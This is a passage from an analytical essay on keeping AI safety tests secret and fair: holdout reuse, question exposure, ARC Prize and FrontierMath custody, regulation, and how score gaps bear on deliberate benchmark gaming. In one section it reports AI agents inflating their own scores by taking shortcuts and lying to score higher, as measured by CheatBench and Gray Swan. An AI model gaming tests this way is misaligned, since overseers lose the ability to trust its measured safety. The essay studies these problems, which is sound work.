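On a 1,000-question test, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first quantity by 10 but raises the second by only about 14%.

The guarantee is much too loose to support a release rule, though. For 200 submissions and 1,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's theorem, with its constants included, guarantees only that the reported best score is within about 34 points of its true value, at 95% confidence. The Ladder did far better in their simulation, where its error was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of the random submissions. In the example above, that would be about 4 points.

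### The reusable holdout

A *holdout* is a set of questions that a developer doesn't use in training. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a way to use one repeatedly. The method closely resembles an audit in which the developer has a practice set and the tester has a hidden one.

1. The developer submits a system, and the tester scores it on both sets.
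2. If the two scores are close, the tester returns the practice score, which the developer already knows. The developer learns only that there was no large gap.
3. If the scores are far apart, the tester returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the tester stops answering.

The tester also adds noise to the threshold for "close", so the developer can't find it by trial and error. The number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. It grows faster with the budget, which is the number of times a developer may be caught with a large gap. A developer can therefore submit many times if its practice scores hold up, but will soon use up its budget if it keeps overfitting.

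As with the Ladder, the proof shows how the error grows but doesn't give a practical test length. With a budget of one, the theorem requires about 5.5 million hidden questions to guarantee answers within 5 points for 100 submissions at 95% confidence.

Dwork and colleagues' second method, which returns a single yes or no, suits a release rule much better. Suppose a developer submits one version after another until one passes, and the tester says only "pass" or "fail". Before the first pass, the developer has heard only "fail", so it can't have used those results to tailor later versions to the test questions. If each unsafe version has a chance $\beta$ of passing by luck, the chance that any of $k$ unsafe versions passes is at most $k\beta$.

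The model in the earlier example, which would refuse 93% of requests when the rule demands 95%, has about a 0.6% chance of passing a 1,000-request form by luck, so ten attempts give it at most a 6% chance. On a 100-request form, each attempt has a 29% chance, and ten versions with independent results would have a 97% chance of including at least one pass.

These results suggest some rules for a hidden safety test:

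- Report only "pass" or "fail" while the form is in use, or a new score only after a clear improvement.
- Fix the number of attempts in advance, and choose a form long enough that luck is unlikely to produce a pass within that number.
- Count attempts by company, because *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder needs hidden data in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. A company with five accounts would need a test five times as long.
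- Replace the form once a developer has used up its attempts.

All the proofs assume that the developer learns only what the tester reports. If the questions have passed through the developer's servers and it has kept them, limiting attempts will not protect them.

### How often each question appears

Exam boards have long had to decide how often they can reuse a question. von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, describe how the Duolingo English Test monitors its bank of questions. Their main measure is the *effective bank size*, the number of complete tests the bank could supply before any question repeats:

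$$\text{EBS} = \frac{\text{questions in the bank}}{\text{questions per test}}$$

They recommend an effective bank size of at least 20 for a high-stakes test. A safety test that gives every model all its questions has an effective bank size of 1, the lowest possible.

Even a large bank can wear out quickly if the tester keeps choosing the same questions. Duolingo's team therefore multiplies the bank size by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly the tests draw on the bank. A bank with an effective size of 40 and an evenness of 0.25 offers as much protection as 10 separate tests. Another common rule is that no question should appear in more than about 20% of tests.

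These limits suit people, who forget most questions and usually sit an exam only a few times. A company can store every question it receives and use them to train all its later models, so an AI tester should track exposure separately for each developer. Suppose a bank holds 12,000 prompts and each test draws 600 at random, which gives an effective size of 20. After ten tests, the developer will have received about 40% of the prompts in the next one. If the tester never sends the same developer the same prompt twice, the bank will supply 20 entirely new tests before it runs out.

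*Adaptive tests*, which choose each question based on the answers so far, need fewer questions. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models with a private bank of 2,815 Chinese medical exam questions. Their adaptive test used 1.3% of the bank, about 37 questions, and its results correlated at 0.988 with those from the whole bank.

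A shorter test exposes fewer questions each time, but models of similar ability will tend to get the same ones. A tester can also easily disclose a whole question bank, as happened in this experiment. To check the short test, the researchers gave every model the whole bank. They reached commercial models such as GPT-4 over the internet, so several companies' servers received all 2,815 questions.

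### ARC Prize: public, semi-private and private sets

The ARC Prize Foundation's tests measure reasoning rather than safety, but few other testers have documented their custody rules as fully. In the first two versions, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The foundation learned the risk of reusing private tasks from four competitions held between 2020 and 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that all four used the same 100 tasks and together gave entrants an estimated 10,000 scores. Each score revealed little, but entrants could have combined many scores to tune their programs to those tasks.

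The foundation now has three sets of questions for each test. Anyone can use the public set. The semi-private set is for models that run on their developers' servers. The foundation acknowledges that this set may leak over time, even though providers agree not to keep the data (the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*). Only a few trusted parties have access to the fully private set. In the 2025 competition, entrants saw semi-private scores while the contest was open, and the foundation reported private scores only once, after it closed (the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025*). The foundation releases a new version of the test roughly every year.

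To detect overfitting, the foundation compares public and semi-private scores. For outside submissions in 2024, it counted a score as overfit if the two differed by more than 10 points. One of the four results in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) exceeded this limit, with 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. But the foundation says the public tasks in that version were easier, which could account for part of the gap.

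For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation considers the two sets better matched and allows scores on them to differ by only 3 points. This seems too strict for sets of 120 tasks. If the tasks were random draws from one pool, the scores of a system that solves 75% of them would differ by more than 3 points about 60% of the time by chance. Careful matching reduces that figure but is unlikely to remove the problem. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, a gap just over the limit. Its developers had tuned it on the public tasks, so slight overfitting is plausible, but a 3.2-point gap is too small to establish it.

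The public tasks are already exposed, so the foundation also treats a narrowing gap as a possible warning that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from training a model on imitations. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that this has probably happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the grid's numbers by the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This suggests that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show that any hidden tasks had leaked.

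The foundation therefore made the 110 hidden games in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. This makes imitations less useful for practice, but also makes the gap between public and hidden scores much harder to interpret. The foundation's documents are inconsistent about which way the gap should go. The April 2026 paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones and allows a difference of 15 points. If a model scored 30% on the public games and 20% on the semi-private ones, that would look normal based on the paper but odd based on the policy.

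### FrontierMath: a developer that owns the questions

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of them. The company can see the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch keeps as a holdout, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems before announcing its o3 model, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged that a contract had limited what Epoch could say about the funding, even to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

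Nothing here shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But outsiders can't check a verbal promise, and a company can fit a model to a test without training on its questions.

The holdout is a safeguard, but a small one. If a model solves 25% of the 250 problems that OpenAI can see, the margin of error on the difference between that score and its holdout score is about 13 points, even if the holdout is equally hard. Comparing the two scores could therefore reveal severe inflation but would probably miss a gap of 5 or 10 points.

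### China: companies write the questions and officials retest

In China, an AI company has to build its own question bank before it can offer a chatbot to the public. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from the national standards committee TC260, calls for at least 2,000 questions to test what a model generates. It also requires at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95%, and at least 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5%. "Security" here includes political censorship as well as discrimination and privacy.

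A company can run this assessment itself, so it may write the questions, train the model and mark the answers. This arrangement offers little protection against inflated scores beyond catching a model that refuses everything.

The protection comes from a second test. Officials put their own questions to companies' models before approving them, the Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024). An employee of one company said it failed the first time without a clear explanation, then asked other companies for advice, made some guesses and passed months later. Such vague feedback protects the officials' questions but leaves an honest company unsure what to fix. Press reports also describe firms that coach companies for the test. A coaching firm with many clients can piece together what officials ask, much as a competitor with many accounts can learn more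 from a leaderboard.

### What the law allows

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its power under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents aren't enough to determine compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts, request access to the model over the internet or by other technical means, and fine a developer that refuses access.

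The Act leaves the choice of questions to the Commission, so it permits fresh tests without requiring them. Because a request for access must give its reasons and a deadline, the developer would know that an evaluation was coming, though not what was in it.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. Neither measure determines who writes the test questions. An auditor could comply by reviewing the developer's own test records, which would leave an inflated score undetected. A company can also prepare for an audit it expects every year.

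In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could get the right version of the model and watch how staff test it. But if they run their questions on the company's computers, the questions can leak just as any other evaluator's can. The arrangement is also voluntary, so a company can withdraw its invitation.

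Even without legal powers, an auditor can test a released model unannounced through an ordinary customer account, where its questions are mixed in with everyone else's. But the developer may block an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests, and this method can't be used before a model's release.

### Secrecy against scrutiny

Keeping questions secret makes a bad test harder to notice. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they were public. Outsiders can't check a hidden test for wrong answers or repeat the result, so they have to trust the custodian as much as they would otherwise have to trust the developer.

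Keeping test questions secret is especially hard on a developer that fails. If a regulator blocks a release because a model refused only 93% of requests, the company will reasonably want to know whether the other 7% were really harmful. On a form with 1,000 requests, showing it all 70 failures would expose 7% of the form. That seems reasonable for a decision this important, provided the tester then retires those requests and uses a different form for any retest. An independent reviewer could instead examine the disputed requests without showing them to the company, which protects the form better but gives the company less chance to argue its case.

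Publishing each form after its last use would meet many of these objections. Outsiders could then look for faulty questions and rerun the test on any model that is still available. The tester could prove that it had not altered the form by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file before the test. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. A developer could still contest the result, though perhaps only months after the decision.

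The tester would need a steady supply of new forms, each equated with the last. It would also need to decide when to retire a form, and safety tests have no established rules for this. Li and colleagues, in their study of safety-test developers, note that software makers issue notices when a version goes out of support, while safety tests have no equivalent and people keep using them long after conditions have changed. Announcing a fixed retirement date or limit on uses in advance would also stop a tester from retiring a form just because it disliked the results.

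Developers could also practise on published forms and imitate them. Each new form should therefore include some kinds of request that earlier forms did not, although this makes equating harder. Publishing tests of dangerous capabilities may be unsafe however old the tests are, because a good question about building a weapon can itself help someone who wants one. A tester could let vetted reviewers inspect those forms and publish only the reviewers' findings, but everyone else would then have to rely on the reviewers.

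## What a score gap can establish about intentional gaming

A secret, well-matched audit test can show that a developer's official score was too favourable. The gap between the two scores is not direct evidence of cheating, which depends on what the developer's staff did and why.

### From a difference to an accusation

An accusation of gaming rests on five claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

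| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| The scores differ | The two results | Chance, or a harder audit test |
| They differ by more than error and difficulty explain | Margins of error and an equated audit test | Different tools, prompts or scoring |
| The official score is inflated | The same model and conditions on both tests | Leaked questions, or shortcuts the model found itself |
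| The developer's actions inflated it | Training records, or versions of the model from before and after the training | Accidental contamination, or routine tuning |
| The developer meant to inflate it | Evidence of what staff knew and wanted | A misunderstanding of the rules |

A score gap alone can support at most the claim that the official score is inflated, and only if the auditor has accounted for chance and for differences in difficulty and test conditions.

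In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) measured a score gap on TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. They wrote new questions by hand to match one category of the test, then gave 20 models both the new questions and the public ones. Some models scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for GPT-4.

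To check whether the old and new questions were equally difficult, they also tested three models whose training had ended before TruthfulQA came out, and found no significant gap for any of them. The margin of error was 7 to 8 points for two of the models and about 3 for the third, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain a 13-point gap. People shown two old questions and a new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

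The paper concludes that without meaningful oversight, "model developers *will* game evaluations". It defines gaming as any process that leads to a systematic gap, which would include a web crawler accidentally copying the questions. If gaming means deliberate action, the results don't support the conclusion. They also don't clearly show that memorization caused the gaps. Deng and colleagues, whose results the paper cites, asked three of the models to fill in a hidden wrong answer from TruthfulQA. Mistral 7B succeeded most often (15%) but had the smallest gap of the three, while GPT-3.5 succeeded least often (10%) and had the largest.

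A model can also inflate its own score. In one set of tasks in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, agents could find the paper the answers came from. Attempts that closely matched the paper's text averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take such shortcuts. Rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In similar tests by the security company Gray Swan, rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

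Differences this large suggest that a developer's training methods matter. But training that rewards high scores can teach a model to take shortcuts even if no one intended it. The developer's intent comes into question once its staff know about the shortcuts and still present the score as sound.

### Comparisons that strengthen the case

An auditor can rule out more explanations by measuring the gap in other models, such as those whose developers had no reason to game the test. If the suspect model has a gap of 12 points and these control models average 3, the other 9 points remain unexplained. Chicago's control classes served the same purpose.

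Models trained before the original test was published are good controls for whether the fresh tasks are harder. They can't help separate gaming from accidental contamination, though, because their training data could not have contained the questions. To separate the two, the auditor needs models trained on similar web data at about the same time by developers who gained nothing from the score, such as a university group. Even then, a larger gap in the suspect model could be accidental, because its developer may have collected more of the web.

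Scores may also be inflated only on questions that the developer could have seen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing public tasks with matched, unreleased ones, while keeping the model, tools, number of retries and scoring the same. The auditor then removes the worst-matched pairs and checks whether the gap remains. If it does, the model was probably familiar with the public tasks, but a web crawler could have collected them without anyone at the company knowing.

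A developer with private access to the questions could game the test, but access alone doesn't show that it did. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that OpenAI's deal with Epoch AI, the maker of FrontierMath, "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That may be a fair objection to the deal, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

The timing of a gap can also be evidence of intentional gaming. Suppose a developer's model refuses 88% of harmful requests on the official test and 87% on an audit test. A regulator then makes 95% on the official test a condition of release, and the developer's next model scores 96% on the official test and 89% on the audit test. The gap has grown from 1 point to 7 just as the test became binding, much as the gap for European cars grew after the EU announced its CO2 standard. However, people discuss and copy a test more once it becomes important,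 so the next model's training data may contain more of it even if the developer did not intend it.

Many AI safety tests have no such date. One test developer told Li and colleagues that a good or bad score has no clear consequences, except that a company can say its product is fine. He thought companies often publicised these tests "as a part of PR campaign". Publicity gives a company a reason to want a high score, but that reason seldom starts on a particular day.

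If developers game tests, the gap should also be larger where more is at stake. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for this pattern in capability tests created since 2024. It estimated each model's ability twice, once from nine tests for which at least one of eight leading developers had published a result, and once from ten for which none had. The estimates averaged 0.12 units higher on the tests with published results, equal to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the tests often produced differences nearly as large, so the result is not clear evidence of gaming.

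One developer could still be gaming its tests, and this might not show in an average over many models. A clearer difference would not have proved gaming either, because the tests developers care about tend to be the best known, and the web contains more copies of them.

### How far a gap should change one's mind

Suppose that 10% of developers game a certain test. A large gap appears in 70% of the gamed cases and in 10% of the honest ones, where it comes from bad luck, accidental contamination or a harder audit test. Among 1,000 developers, 100 game the test and 70 of them show a large gap. Of the 900 honest developers, 90 show one too. The probability that a developer with a large gap gamed the test is therefore

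$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.70}{0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90 \times 0.10} = \frac{70}{160} \approx 44\%$$

The gap has made gaming much more likely than before, but more than half of the developers who show one are honest.

Suppose the auditor also finds an independent sign that is five times as likely if the developer gamed the test as if it did not. The odds of gaming rise from 70:90 to 350:90, or a probability of about 80%.

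These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how common gaming is to begin with:

| Share of developers who game | After a large gap | After a large gap and the second sign | After no large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 44% | 80% | 4% |
| 30% | 75% | 94% | 13% |

Nobody knows what share of AI developers game safety tests, so two people could agree completely about a score gap and still reasonably disagree about whether the developer gamed the test.

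The second sign must also be independent of the gap. Suppose the sign is that the model can recite test questions, which happens with half of the developers who game the test and a tenth of those who don't. Recitation is then five times as likely under gaming overall, but the ratio is smaller among developers with large gaps, because accidental contamination causes both recitation and gaps. If 40% of the honest developers with large gaps have models that recite questions, the sign raises the probability of gaming only from 44% to 49%. Analysing the same two scores in a new way adds no evidence. Kaur makes the general point that rescoring a safety test cannot extract more evidence than the original result contained.

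Investigators often report how unlikely a result is to occur by chance, and readers can easily mistake this for the probability of innocence. *Cheating our children* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2012) reported that 196 of the 3,125 largest American school districts had so many suspicious test scores that the probability of chance alone producing them was less than one in 1,000. Chance should produce only about three such districts, so the results in nearly all of the 196 probably had some other cause.

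The cause may not have been cheating, since a change in which pupils took the test could also move scores sharply. The newspaper acknowledged that its statistics could not prove cheating. *Statistical techniques for studying anomaly in test results*, a review of such methods, notes that odd results can also arise when a test doesn't suit the candidates' level or when candidates answer in unusual ways.

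In a court case over the American SAT exam, four students had given the same 42 correct answers on 85 verbal questions, and at least three of them had agreed on 17 wrong ones. Experts for the testing company ETS put the odds of so much agreement by chance at less than one in 300 billion, according to Education Week's *Judge Upholds E.T.S. Policy in Case on Suspected Cheating* (1983). The students' lawyer called the company's index "statistical garbage", but the judge upheld the company's policy. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that the answers were not independent, not who copied from whom or whether all four students took part.

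### Why a small gap doesn't prove honesty

In the example with 10% of developers gaming, finding no large gap lowers the probability of gaming to about 4%. The 4% figure depends on gaming usually producing a large gap. If a developer's preparation also helps on the audit test, or if its model recognises both as tests, a large gap might appear in only 20% of gamed cases. Finding no large gap would then lower the probability only from 10% to 9%.

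Gaming can also fail to raise a score. A developer might train a model on leaked questions it could already answer, which would leave the score unchanged. An auditor would correctly find no inflation, even though the developer had tried to cheat. The attempt would still matter to a regulator deciding how far to trust the developer's other results.

### Evidence that bears on intent

Training records can show whether and how test questions entered the training data. Some test makers mark their files with a *canary string*, a unique code that developers can use to filter the test out of their training data. If a model can reproduce the code, its developer probably trained it on the file, although the model may have seen the code quoted elsewhere. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out that copies of a test often lack the code, so its absence proves little. Records showing that someone removed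 the codes and kept the questions would be far stronger evidence of intent than a score gap.

Records of routine tuning are harder to interpret, because developers who repeatedly adjust a system to raise its score may believe they are improving it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that teams can train on test sets, submit repeatedly or report only their best results without breaking the field's current norms. So a developer may have acted deliberately without thinking it was cheating.

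Internal messages can show what people knew. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. A spokesperson said OpenAI was committed to safety.

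The emails concerned security rather than test scores, but similar messages could settle a dispute about gaming. They would have to show that staff expected a change to raise the score without making the model safer, and that staff made the change for that reason.

Investigators can also compare the tested model with the released one. A company makes a special version deliberately, as Meta did with the one it submitted to LMArena. But companies build many versions for ordinary reasons, so investigators also need to know who chose that version for the test and what the company told the tester.

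Whistleblowers and admissions provide the most direct evidence of intent. Volkswagen's confession settled a question that more than a year of measurements had left open. A whistleblower may have a grudge or know only part of the story, so an accusation is most useful when it leads investigators to documents they can check. A company might admit only to a procedural error because the penalty is smaller than for fraud.

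### Three ways to respond to a gap

A regulator could treat a gap only as grounds for investigation. Washington, D.C.'s education office, OSSE, does this with school tests. In *DC Statewide Test Integrity Investigations*, OSSE cautions that violations "do not necessarily indicate wrongdoing or intentional misconduct". OSSE lists innocent reasons why pupils change wrong answers to right ones, such as reconsidering or having filled in the wrong line. In the example, this approach protects the 56% of developers with large gaps who are honest. But the inflated score stands during the investigation, which can also lack independence. OSSE has school districts investigate their own schools, although it can see their records as they work.

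The regulator could instead require the developer to explain the gap. The developer has the training data, the test logs and the earlier versions of the model, so it can usually find the cause much more easily than an outsider could. New York law gives people who take standardised exams a similar chance to respond. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, the testing company must notify them of its suspicions and allow up to 15 working days for a reply before it reaches a final decision. *Benchmarking is Broken* notes that AI tests generally have no appeals process.

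However, an honest developer may be unable to explain a gap, especially if the cause is a reworded question in a huge training set. A dishonest developer can offer plausible explanations for months, as Volkswagen did. The rule therefore needs a deadline, a duty to keep records and a stated consequence if the explanation is inadequate.

Under a third policy, the regulator corrects the score regardless of fault, as the EU has begun to do for plug-in hybrids. There is a strong argument for doing this in AI safety, because a model that refuses too few harmful requests is just as dangerous to the public whether its developer cheated or was careless. A model that refuses 96% of the official requests but only 85% of equally hard new ones should fail a 95% rule without any inquiry into the developer's motives.

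The correction should be based on the model's own audit result, because an average correction can be badly wrong for an individual case. Reardon and colleagues found that subtracting the average excess from every state's test trend reduced the typical error only from 0.087 to 0.074 standard deviations. If the audit is too uncertain to decide the case, the regulator can order a longer one. An honest developer would then face a delay, but the regulator would not have accused it of gaming.

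Correction alone is a weak deterrent, because a developer caught with an inflated score loses only what it gained by gaming. A regulator could combine these policies by correcting the score at once, since a release decision can't wait for a long investigation, and asking the developer to explain the gap. It could then investigate the cases that remain suspicious and penalize developers only when it finds evidence of intent.

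### False accusations and random audits

A false accusation can damage an honest company and make people take later accusations less seriously. Critics accused OpenAI of cheating with its o3 model on the ARC-AGI reasoning test, which OpenAI denied. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues cite the dispute as an example of unverifiable claims eroding trust. They argue that developers should publish how much of each test appears in their training data, which would also help honest developers defend themselves.

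Investigators who expect to find wrongdoing may read too much into ordinary records. Reardon and colleagues faced a similar risk when searching state records for test changes they might have missed. They listed cases where the state and national trends differed by more than 0.15 standard deviations, mixed in others where the difference was below 0.05, and reviewed each state's documents without knowing which kind of case it was. They found changes only in the cases with large differences, so the pattern did not come from their expectations.

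An investigator of AI companies could similarly review several developers' training records after someone else has removed the names, including records from developers without a score gap. This would also show how often honest companies have records that look suspicious.

Random audits may deter gaming if developers expect to lose more than they gain. Let $B$ be what a developer gains from an undeserved pass, $q$ the chance of an audit, $s$ the chance that the audit exposes the inflated score, and $F$ the penalty on top of losing the pass. Gaming then pays on average when

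$$(1 - qs)\,B > qs\,F$$

If an audit exposes 70% of gamed scores and the regulator audits every model, a penalty of 0.43 times the gain is enough to make gaming unprofitable. If it audits one model in ten, the penalty must be about 13 times the gain. If the regulator imposes the penalty only where it can prove intent, and it can do so in only a fifth of the exposed cases, the penalty must be five times as large.

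Chicago's early random retests were probably too rare to deter many teachers. The district retested roughly 100 of its almost 7,000 classrooms a year, so a cheating teacher had about a 1.4% chance of a retest and was unlikely to be punished even then. In 2002, Jacob and Levitt's method selected 72 classes for retesting, and they estimated that about 200 classes cheated each year. If nearly all 72 had cheated, a cheating class had about a one in three chance of being retested. Jacob and Levitt left the deterrent effect of the resulting punishments for later research.

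Targeted audits catch more cheats for the same money, but developers who learn what triggers an audit can avoid the trigger. Random audits don't have this weakness, and being selected doesn't imply suspicion because anyone can be selected. There are far fewer leading AI developers than classrooms in Chicago, so a regulator could audit all of them and randomize only the date and the questions.

Auditing developers regardless of suspicion also shows how often large gaps occur across the industry. If regulators investigate a random sample of developers, with and without gaps, they can start replacing the invented 10% and 70% with estimates. But if some gaming produces no gap and investigators also miss it, regulators will underestimate how common gaming is and overestimate how often it produces a large gap.
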